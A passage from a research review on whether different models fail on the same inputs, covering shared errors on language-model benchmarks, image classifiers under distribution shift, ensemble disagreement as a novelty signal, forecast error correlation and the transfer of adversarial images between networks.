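|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best model | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Average error correlation | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| All 15 models wrong | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Some other model right when the best is wrong | 57% | 80% |

The last row is calculated from the others. On the easier mix, the best model was wrong on 7.7% of questions and all the models were wrong on 3.3%, so at least one other model was right on the remaining 4.4%. On the harder set, the best model was wrong on 15% of questions, and at least one other model was right on most of those, or 12% of the full set. By this measure, the other models could help more on the hard questions.

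Getting that benefit requires knowing which model to believe on each question. On the harder set, the average trio scored 10 percentage points lower by voting than its best member did alone, compared with 2 points lower on the easier mix. On the easier mix, Chen also tested four automatic routers, which try to send each question to the right model. None captured more than about 9% of the possible gain.

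The fall in correlation from 0.46 to 0.38 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The easier set pools four kinds of question that probably differ in difficulty, while MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark. Pooling questions of different difficulty raises correlation even if the models stay the same, as mixing routine and unusual cases does.

Kohli's data point the other way. On the 179 items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30. Over all 1,000 items it was 0.39. Here too one of the two sets is a mixture, so some of the increase may come from pooling. Across Kohli's four data sets, there was no steady trend at all:

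| Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| 72.0% | 0.39 |
| 77.7% | 0.35 |
| 88.7% | 0.33 |
| 92.7% | 0.44 |

If difficulty pushes error correlation in one direction, the push is too small to see through differences between data sets.

### The guessing floor

How often models fail together depends more clearly on a question's format than on its difficulty. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each with four options. Chen gave 130 of them to 52 models, and each question got a correct answer from at least one model. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 gave usable answers to 79 questions, and all 18 were wrong on ten of those (12.7%). Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

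Much of this comes from guessing. Suppose that no model knows the answer to a four-option question and each picks at random. The probability that all 18 models are wrong is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%, so at least one will almost always guess correctly and make the question look answerable. With ten options, the probability that all 18 are wrong rises to 15%. When a question has no options to choose from, a lucky guess is very unlikely, so if no model knows the answer, all of them will usually get it wrong.

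Guessing also lowers the measured correlation between two models' errors. If two models know the answers to exactly the same half of the questions and are given no options, both are wrong on the other half, and their errors have a correlation of 1. With four options and random guessing, each is wrong on 37.5% of questions, both are wrong on 28%, and the correlation falls to 0.6, even though the models know no more than before.

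But real models do not guess at random, and their shared preferences for certain wrong options cancel some of this effect. Nine judges choosing at random among the three labels in Kohli's task would all have been wrong on about 26 of 1,000 items. The actual judges were each right about two-thirds of the time, yet all nine were wrong on 51. Similarly, 15 models guessing at random on the Colombian benchmark's 305 four-option questions would all have missed about four of the same questions. The actual models were right about three quarters of the time, yet all 15 missed the same five questions.

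### How few cases these rates rest on

An all-models-wrong rate depends on a handful of questions, so it comes with a wide margin of error. These are Chen's counts, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Questions | Models | All wrong | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier mix | 15 | 16 of 480 | 3.3% | 1.9–5.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1–6.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
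| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA with options | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA without options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The rate is slightly lower on the harder mathematics set than on the easier one, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference is not meaningful. The clearest contrast is between GPQA with and without options, though its size is uncertain. There was no automatic way to grade written answers, so five language models voted on whether each one was correct. The number of questions that every tested model missed is three if one vote is enough to count an answer as correct, and 19 if all five are required. The rate without options is therefore between 3.8% and 24%, depending on how strict the grading is.

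Other features of the comparison could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. A group of 52 models is less likely than a group of 18 to be unanimously wrong, so some of the gap may come from group size. But Chen left out 51 questions because at least one model's answer was missing or cut off. The models that answered those questions did much worse on them, which suggests that the true rate without options is higher than 12.7%. And if judges tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own, as Goel and colleagues found, some joint failures may have been graded as correct.

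### Is it the models or the questions?

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues adjust for how accurate each model is but treat all questions as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* challenges this, and Nikhil Garg worked on both it and the study by Kim and colleagues. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* reanalyses the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to grade pupils and questions together. Each model j gets an ability θ, and each question i gets an easiness d and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Then

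P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The analysis subtracts this probability from what the model actually did, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and then measures the correlation between the leftovers of different models. That is one way to estimate excess correlation.

When every question was assumed to be equally easy, the residuals were strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. Letting easiness vary removed most of that correlation. On this reading, models fail together mainly because some questions are hard.

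But estimating difficulty from the models' own answers can hide real similarity between the models. Suppose ten copies of one model all miss the same 20 questions out of 100, and difficulty is the share of models that miss a question. Those 20 questions have a difficulty of 100% and the other 80 have a difficulty of 0%. Difficulty then perfectly predicts whether each answer is right, so no excess correlation remains, even though the ten models are identical.

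Adding ten unrelated models that each miss 30% of questions at random lowers the difficulty of the 20 questions to about 65% and raises that of the other 80 to about 15%. Every copy then does worse than expected on the 20 questions and better than expected on the 80. The copies' leftovers are identical, so their correlation is 1.

The same pattern appeared in the paper's own experiment, which trained 57 models, 40 of them random forests, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The random forests' errors looked unrelated when analysed alone, but a correlation among them appeared as the analysis added other kinds of models. OpenAI's models on HELM also seemed unrelated when analysed alone and correlated once the analysis included other companies' models. So shared errors are hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

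For HELM, the paper leaves open whether the models are nearly independent or all so similar that the method cannot distinguish the two cases. The Hugging Face results were clearer. When the analysis allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models split into two clusters. These corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families than to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, which had little to do with the split. The paper concludes that at least some of the shared error in the Hugging Face data is real.

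Kohli avoids this circularity by using human ratings of difficulty. On the main data set, nine independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94% by voting, but the actual panel scored 72%. Differences in human-rated difficulty explained only 6.8% of that 22-point gap, or 13.5% with a finer grading. On all three data sets with human ratings, these differences left at least two thirds of the gap unexplained. Some of the rest may come from difficulty specific to machines, which human ratings miss.

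Tieman and Markou's baseline has a milder form of the circularity. It is calculated from the other 36 models, so it already includes any mistake that most models make, and only the errors a pair shares beyond that are counted. This helps in choosing a partner for a given model, but it leaves out the most dangerous errors for a panel, the ones nearly every model makes. Chen's counts avoid the problem, since a question that 18 models missed is a joint failure whatever the reason, but they don't show whether a nineteenth model from somewhere else would have got it right.

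### Hard is not the same as new

The Colombian benchmark lists the likely cause of failure for its ten hardest questions, each of which at most one of the 15 models got right. The answer to one question depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was newer than the models' training data, and the benchmark describes another question as "nuanced/recent". Two questions relied on a government resolution that the prompt did not include. In two more, the right answer was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a specific option instead. The rest involved ambiguous wording, disputed legal doctrine, details of a particular case and an option that gave two different percentages for the same figure. New information was therefore clearly the reason for failure on one of the ten questions, and perhaps on two.

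This is one benchmark with a short list, but the causes are ordinary ones for exams, and a high all-models-wrong rate on another hard test could easily come from a similar mixture. Some of these causes resemble what happens in unusual conditions. A missing document is a common shock, like a failed sensor. The court ruling is a small example of a change in the world that happened after all the models had stopped learning, and 14 of the 15 got that question wrong as a result.

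The evidence on format probably carries over to unfamiliar situations better than the evidence on difficulty. Someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar disease does not give it four options, one of which is right. The model is therefore unlikely to be right by guessing, and the joint failure rates from free-response questions are more relevant. But a decision about whether to evacuate a building has only two answers, so at least one model will usually be right by luck, and all the models that are wrong will give the same wrong answer.

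The results are also a reason not to assume that models bought from two companies will make independent errors. If models from different developers share mistakes on ordinary exam questions, anyone who claims they will not share mistakes elsewhere should have to provide evidence.

Testing models on hard questions cannot show how they behave when the material itself changes. D'Amour and colleagues found that models diverged when the data changed, and a harder exam of the same kind might not bring out that divergence. To test the effect of novelty, researchers would need to compare questions of equal difficulty from before and after the models' training ended, or keep the task the same and change something about the input that the models had always been able to rely on.

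## Models tested on data unlike their training data

Image classifiers allow a comparison that exam questions do not, because researchers can change the picture while keeping the task the same. The correct label for a photograph of a cat is still "cat" after someone blurs it or turns it into a line drawing. The classic studies date from 2020 to 2022, when networks were much weaker than today's. Several checked whether different networks failed on the same pictures, which average accuracy cannot show.

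### The same pictures defeat different networks

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 image networks with ten people. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the test pictures looked quite different. Some were line drawings or black silhouettes, and others were "cue conflict" images, which put the texture of one object on the shape of another, such as elephant skin on a cat. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

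They compared pairs of observers using error consistency, the accuracy-corrected score that Goel and colleagues later adapted for language models. A score of 0 means that two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures no more often than expected by chance. For two equally accurate observers, the score equals their error correlation r.

On the cue-conflict images, the standard network ResNet-50 had a similarity score of 0.71 with CORnet-S, which is modelled on the visual system of primates. Pairs of people averaged 0.33, and ResNet-50 scored 0.07 with a person. The most similar networks were DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which scored 0.79 despite having 121 and 18 layers and connecting them differently.

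An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as correct only if it named the shape. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were each correct 18% of the time, while the ten people ranged from 62% to 86%. A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant is judging by texture, and the other networks do the same. The two networks' error-consistency score of 0.71 means that both were wrong on about 78% of the images. Both would have been wrong on 67% even if their errors were unrelated, so most of their joint failure came from each network's high error rate.

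The study also doesn't show that strange pictures made the networks' errors more alike. Showing that would require higher scores than on ordinary photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues mention earlier work that found extremely high similarity between networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures too.

### Why the networks err alike

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. Some were transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches, and others had learned from images without labels. On sketches, most of the models still got the same images wrong.

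They suspect that the cause is the training data. Any collection of photographs contains shortcuts, such as a texture that usually goes with one kind of object, and a flexible enough network will find them whatever its design. If that is right, two designs with the same training data should make similar errors, and one design with two different sets of training data should not. A network whose design prevents it from using the shortcuts should also stand apart. They tested these predictions by comparing ResNet-50 with four other networks:

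| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted styles | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: different design, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Transformer: very different design, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 again, but trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
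| BagNet-9: can use only small patches of an image | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The pattern mostly fits, but changing the training data made almost no difference on silhouettes, and limiting the network to small patches made little difference on cue conflict. The low score of 0.09 for painted styles could also come from a difference in accuracy. The retrained network had trained on pictures like these, which were new only to the other network, so it was probably much better at them, and two networks with very different accuracy cannot have a high score.

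Models trained on far more data made errors less like those of the standard networks. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions, and a model called SWSL learned from 940 million images. On sketches, both made errors much more like people's, and some of the models trained on more data resembled people more than they resembled the standard networks. Across all 17 sets, however, a large gap remained between models and people. These results suggest considering a model's training data before its design when choosing it to check another model. They also suggest that human checkers become less independent of models as models come to see more like people.

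### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models get worse on shifted data in a very regular way. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The points fell close to a straight line once the accuracies were on a scale that stretches the ends near 0% and 100%:

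Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + constant

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a newer set that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. The line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. The linear fit was nearly as close for pictures with artificial fog and for satellite photographs from later years.

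A regular fall in accuracy supports only the first of the three claims, that each model errs more often. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring joint failure by recording how often two networks give the same answer. This agreement fell on shifted data and, like accuracy, followed a line when plotted against its value on the original data. Where both lines fit the data closely, they had nearly the same slope and intercept.

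Agreement in this sense is not error correlation, but we can work out roughly what the two lines imply together. Take two networks that are each 95% accurate on familiar pictures and give the same answer on 95% of them. (Networks that share a design and differ only in their random seed often agree about as often as they are right.) Suppose that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer half the time. The slopes and constants that Baek and colleagues report for the newer CIFAR set then give:

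| | Familiar pictures | Newer pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Each network's accuracy | 95% | 87.9% |
| Both give the same answer | 95% | 88.6% |
| Both wrong | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| Error correlation | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The last two rows follow from the first two, because the networks give the same answer only when both are right or both make the same mistake. Joint failure rises about two and a half times, while the error correlation barely changes. The correlation would change if matching wrong answers became more or less common on the newer pictures, and we can't tell from agreement alone whether they did. But the two lines can hold without the networks' errors becoming more alike.

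Baek and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation of the accuracy line, which assumes that a less accurate model is unlikely to be right about a picture that a more accurate model gets wrong. If so, a cheap, less accurate model would be of little use for checking an expensive, more accurate one.

The accuracy line and the agreement line fit poorly on the same data sets. The clearest case is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from breast cancer patients. Its test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. According to Baek and colleagues, the accuracy line explains only 26% of the variation on Camelyon17, and the agreement line explains 23%. The accuracy line also fit poorly when Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR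 pictures. On a set of wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when to expect a line, in which two classes of data form round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift can move the clouds closer together, widen each one, and push them in a random direction. With enough dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to the features that any particular linear classifier relies on, so the push barely matters. The other two changes affect every classifier in the same way, which produces the line. The line can fail if the noise changes the shape of the clouds, which may be what happened with the noisy CIFAR pictures, or if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the push. Regular behaviour under accidental shifts is therefore a poor guide to behaviour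 when someone alters images on purpose.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The range of results at the new hospital is what one would expect from underspecification, in which ordinary training can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data and differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues examined it closely by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times and changing only the random seed:

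| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Everyday objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' scores differed over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. Text models can behave the same way. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 result by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Copies of BERT trained with different random seeds did about equally well on a standard test of whether one sentence follows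 from another, but their scores varied widely on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts.

This is compatible with the finding that networks err alike, because the two kinds of study make different comparisons. D'Amour and colleagues compare the spread in accuracy on altered pictures with the tiny spread on ordinary ones. But pixelation also cut the average network's accuracy from 76% to 20%, a fall of 56 points, while the spread between networks was only 2.4 points. Almost all of the damage was therefore common to the 50 networks, and the seed affected only how far each one was from the average.

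Networks with nearly equal accuracy can also disagree often. On ObjectNet the networks' accuracies were within a fraction of a point of each other, yet two of them gave different answers to 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet. They also often made the same mistake. Two networks gave the same answer to the other 49% of the pictures, but each was right on only about 26%, so both must have given the same wrong answer to at least 23%. When two networks agreed, they were therefore wrong at least 47% of the time, compared with at least 10% on ordinary ImageNet, which made agreement a much less reliable sign of a correct answer.

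ImageNet probably favours one solution more strongly than the tissue slides do. Texture is a good guide to the objects in ordinary photographs, so nearly every network trained on ImageNet learns to use it and fails when texture is misleading. The tissue slides seem to allow several ways of telling tumour from healthy tissue that work equally well at the familiar hospitals, but only some of these work at the new one. D'Amour and colleagues found a milder split among ten networks that detect eye disease and differed only in the random start of their final training. For two of these networks, confidence matched accuracy about equally well on four familiar types of camera, but the match differed considerably on a fifth type that was missing from the training data.

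### How strange the pictures are

Test images can differ from the training data by anything from a slight blur to a distortion so severe that nobody could recognise the picture. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used much of the same data as the 2021 study and graded each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy. The distortions fell into four groups: about as easy as the originals, moderately harder, much harder, and so extreme that people did no better than chance.

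People's errors were fairly consistent from person to person on moderately hard pictures, and for some distortions slightly more so than on easy ones. People often chose the same wrong label too, as if blurring had misled them all in the same way. The consistency weakened on much harder pictures and almost vanished on extreme ones. Random guessing would explain this, since two people who guess at random among 16 categories are both wrong 88% of the time, but their errors are unrelated. Joint failure is therefore highest where error correlation is close to zero, which is the correlation Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts for equally hard cases.

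The study compared people with people and models with people, but not models with models, so it doesn't show whether agreement among networks changes in the same way. Networks may still share cues on pictures where people no longer do. Convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet-50, made more human-like errors than transformers on moderately hard pictures, but transformers made more human-like errors on much harder ones. Models trained on both images and text resembled people most consistently, though none agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

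### Whether disagreement warns of novelty

People who run several models often hope that the models will start to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which would alert them even if they couldn't tell which model was right. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They tried to separate ImageNet pictures from nine sets of pictures that belonged to none of the ImageNet classes, including textures, tissue samples and random noise.

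They measured the spread between the networks as

spread = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

If one network assigns a 100% probability that a picture shows a cat and another assigns a 100% probability that it shows a dog, the spread between their predictions is large. If both assign 50% to each animal, the average prediction is the same, but the spread is zero.

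The spread between the five networks' predictions was a poor way to detect unfamiliar pictures. With the threshold set to let through 95% of familiar pictures, it also let through 79% of unfamiliar ones on average. A single network's uncertainty let through 62%, and the average uncertainty of the five let through 57%. Unfamiliar pictures tended to make every network uncertain, so the networks could not disagree confidently. The spread beat the other measures on only one set, ImageNet-O, whose creators had chosen unfamiliar pictures that a trained network was confident about. So disagreement between models may help most when each model's own uncertainty fails to flag unfamiliar data. But all five networks had the same design and training data, so disagreement between models from different companies might work better.

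An alarm that goes off whenever two networks give different answers is a cruder way to detect unfamiliar pictures. Going by D'Amour and colleagues' figures, it would go off for 51% of pictures as strange as those in ObjectNet and 16% of ordinary ones. If one picture in 100 were that strange, only about 3% of the alarms would be for strange pictures.

Disagreement between networks is a much better signal for a whole batch of pictures than for a single one. If all the pictures suddenly come from a new camera and disagreement jumps from 16% to 51%, a few dozen pictures are enough to notice the change. Baek and colleagues used this idea to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. They fitted the agreement line on unlabelled pictures, then used the same line to estimate a network's accuracy. Where the lines held, the estimates were off by at most about two percentage points on average. Agreement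 that did not follow a line was a warning that the estimates might be wrong, and it could also be detected without labels.

### Training models to differ

If networks fail together because they learn the same shortcuts, one remedy is to force them to learn different ones. Teney and colleagues tried this on the tissue slides. They froze all but the last layer of a trained network, then trained 24 versions of that layer side by side, penalizing any two that responded to the same features in the same way.

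The resulting classifiers varied much more in accuracy at the new hospital than ordinarily trained classifiers did. Some did better there and slightly worse on the familiar slides. This shows that training can produce models that behave differently on shifted data, but a wide range of accuracy doesn't guarantee that the models would catch each other's mistakes.

The trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data is a reason to doubt that competition will produce varied models. It also appeared within single runs of ordinary training, where accuracy at the new hospital often fell as accuracy on the familiar slides slowly rose. Teney and colleagues found similar trade-offs on four of five other data sets. Earlier studies had missed them, partly because they looked only at models at the end of training. If all companies keep the version that scores best on familiar data, they may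 all discard the versions that would have coped with the change. Their models would then share a weakness even though no company had copied another.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically whether a single set of training data can produce k accurate models that fail together about as rarely as k models trained on separate sets. If one training run has probability q of producing a model that gets a particular case wrong, then k models trained on separate data all get it wrong with probability q^k. For example, if q is 20%, three such models all miss the case only 0.8% of the time.

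When models share training data, whether they fail together depends on why they fail. If the cause is an unlucky random choice during training, retraining with new random choices helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of joint failure shrinks exponentially with the number of runs if the training procedure is "replicable", meaning that with the same random choices it usually produces exactly the same model even from a different sample of data. If the cause is something missing from the sample, retraining on the same sample doesn't fix it.

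Their example is a small group of qualified applicants who happen not to appear in the training data, so every lender's model turns them down. If the group makes up one applicant in 1,000 and the shared data contain 1,000 applicants, there is a 37% chance that none of them is from the group. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. In the theory, new cases come from the same population as the training data, so more data solves the problem. But a disease that appeared after the data were collected would be missing from any amount of the old data, and random variety among the models would help only by luck.

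### Forecasts of events after training

Unfamiliar material is harder to find for language models, because they are trained on so much text. Geirhos and colleagues had the same difficulty with CLIP in their 2021 study, because nobody outside OpenAI could be sure which kinds of image its private training data contained. Questions about events that happened after training avoid this problem, because the answers cannot be in the training text.

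Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it appears, because the figure depends heavily on how error is defined. The natural definition for a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error then includes the same outcome, which by itself makes the errors correlated.

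Suppose half of the events in a set of questions happen. Two models give an average probability of 70% to the events that happen and 30% to those that don't. Their forecasts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one model's variation is unrelated to the other's. Both models' errors average −0.3 on events that happen and +0.3 on events that don't. The variance that they share is 0.3² = 0.09, and each model has 0.2² = 0.04 of its own, so

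correlation = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.69

The same models' forecasts can instead be counted as wrong only if they fall on the wrong side of 50%. If the forecasts follow bell curves, each model is then wrong about 16% of the time and the error correlation is zero.

Worse forecasters can have more highly correlated errors. If both models know nothing about the events and scatter their forecasts around 50% with the same standard deviation, the shared variance rises to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 between errors defined this way could therefore come from models that share little except caution, or from models that confidently expected the same wrong outcomes. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would distinguish these cases. In the example above, it would be zero in both groups.

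Forecasting questions also vary in how unfamiliar they are. Next month's inflation figure is new to every model, but the training data includes thousands of reports on earlier figures, which indicate roughly what to expect. A set made up mostly of such questions tests how models handle uncertainty about familiar subjects. A question about the course of a disease that appeared last week would better test how they handle unfamiliar ones.

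## Image inputs crafted against one model that fool others

An adversarial example is an image altered to make one particular network fail, yet it often makes other networks fail too. Blurred photographs and line drawings, by contrast, are unfamiliar to all networks in much the same way. The main experiments on adversarial examples date from 2013 to 2023 and used networks far weaker than today's. The failure rates they measured are of historical interest, but the explanations they tested could apply to any model that learns from data.

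The first report of this in neural networks came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a change almost too small to see that led the network to a wrong answer. One might expect such weak points to be accidents of a single network's training. To check, they split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each half. Then they altered test digits until the first network got every one wrong, and showed the results to the second:

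| Test digits | First network wrong | Second network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered just enough to fool the first network | 100% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of similar strength | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| The same alterations, made stronger | 100% | 43% |
| Random noise of that strength | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The second network was trained on none of the first one's images, and noise of the same strength barely affected it. So the two networks must have shared some weak points.

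### How often attacks transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from digits to photographs. They used five networks trained on ImageNet and altered 100 photographs that all five had labelled correctly, so any mistakes on the altered versions were due to the alterations. Images made against one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. The attacks also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image service whose design and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of one set of images made against a single network.

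Other studies found lower transfer rates. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) puts the usual range at about 30–70%. The rate depends heavily on how much the image is changed. Liu and colleagues found that very small changes transferred poorly, even though they fooled the original network. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods that search for the smallest change that works. The resulting images hardly transferred, even to a copy of the same network saved slightly earlier in its training. A transfer rate therefore means little unless we also know how much the images were changed.

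### Boundaries that lie close together

One explanation is that different networks have similar boundaries between labels. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and a network divides this space into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example is an image that someone has moved across a nearby boundary. If a second network's boundary is in almost the same place, the same move crosses both.

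Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close different models' decision boundaries are to each other. They moved each test image in a straight line in each of three directions (towards a real image of another class, towards an adversarial example, and at random) and recorded how far it went before each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary.

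For two neural networks that classified handwritten digits, the first decision boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32 units. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had been trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The attack moved images by 5 units, so it still usually crossed both boundaries.

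They also estimated how many dimensions the vulnerable region around each digit has by counting the mutually perpendicular directions in which a move fools the network. For one simple network they found 44 on average, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. Regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap, just as two random planes in space almost always meet and two random lines almost never do. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions, about 2 of which fooled both.

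Katzir and Elovici relay two objections to this explanation. If networks had similar boundaries, they should make the same wrong choice, and attacks should transfer equally well in both directions, but neither reliably happens. In the experiment with the split digits, the stronger alterations made against the first network fooled the second 43% of the time, but similar alterations made against the second fooled the first only 27% of the time.

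The second objection is weaker than it looks, because transfer can be lopsided even when boundaries are close. Suppose that, in some direction, network A changes its answer at a distance of 1 and network B at a distance of 2. An image pushed just past B's boundary fools both networks, but one pushed just past A's fools only A. As for the first objection, networks can have close boundaries and still give different wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues mapped the regions around one photograph, the correct region ended in nearly the same place for all five networks, but the wrong labels further out differed.

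### Fragile patterns in the data

Close boundaries still need a cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to the training data. They call any number that one can compute from an image a feature, f(x). With two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

- useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- robust if that average stays above zero after the worst small change to each image

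A fragile feature helps a network classify images, but a small change to the pixels can reverse it. In telling cats from dogs, the shape of the ears is a robust feature because a small change cannot alter it. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats may be almost as informative, but it is fragile. Training rewards accuracy from either kind of feature, so networks learn both.

To test this, they altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network classified it wrongly, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the altered photographs look like ordinary ones with the wrong labels. They trained new networks on these photographs and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations were meaningless, the new networks should have learned nothing useful.

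| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strictest test because, if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that classifies by shape will call real dogs cats and be wrong every time. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the fragile patterns that the alterations introduced.

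Attacks may transfer because networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled images made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that attacks on ResNet-50 fooled most often. This fits the explanation, though five designs is a small sample. A result from Tramèr and colleagues also fits. Without using any model, they worked out a small change from the digit images that cut the accuracy of four kinds of model from at least 98% to between 39% and 76%.

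The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite a researcher who deliberately built examples that do not transfer, and these were useless for training a classifier. Some weaknesses therefore seem to be quirks of a single network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the more basic claim that the fragile patterns belong to the data at all. It compared networks trained on images in four ways: predicting labels, matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden parts, and removing noise. Patterns useful to networks trained in one way were of little use to those trained in another, and attacks hardly transferred between them. If this holds up, the shared weak points come from the data and the training goal together, and two networks trained on the same data with different goals would share fewer of them.

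This matters for current image-and-text models, which developers train in more varied ways than the classifiers in these experiments. Attacks would probably transfer less between models whose image-reading parts learned in different ways. Products that reuse the same ready-made part would probably share its weaknesses, even if different companies sell them.

### The same mistake or a different one

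A second network shown an image made to fool the first may classify it correctly, make a different mistake, or make the same mistake, which is the hardest outcome to notice.

Waseda and colleagues counted all three outcomes. In one test they altered 5,000 small photographs to make ResNet-18 choose a particular wrong label out of ten, then showed them to VGG-16, a network with a different design. They repeated the test with images made to fool both ResNet-18 and a third network, DenseNet-121.

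| Outcome | Made against ResNet-18 | Made against ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 resists | 414 | 1,988 |
| Only ResNet-18 is fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 250 | 216 |
| Both wrong, same label | 426 | 842 |

Of the 4,586 images in the first column that fooled ResNet-18, VGG-16 classified 85% correctly, gave a different wrong label to 5% and gave the same wrong label to 9%. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same label 63% of the time, compared with 11% if VGG-16 had picked at random among the nine wrong labels. In the second column, 35% of the images that fooled ResNet-18 also fooled VGG-16, and the two networks gave the same wrong label to 80% of those, but far more images failed to fool ResNet-18 in the first place.

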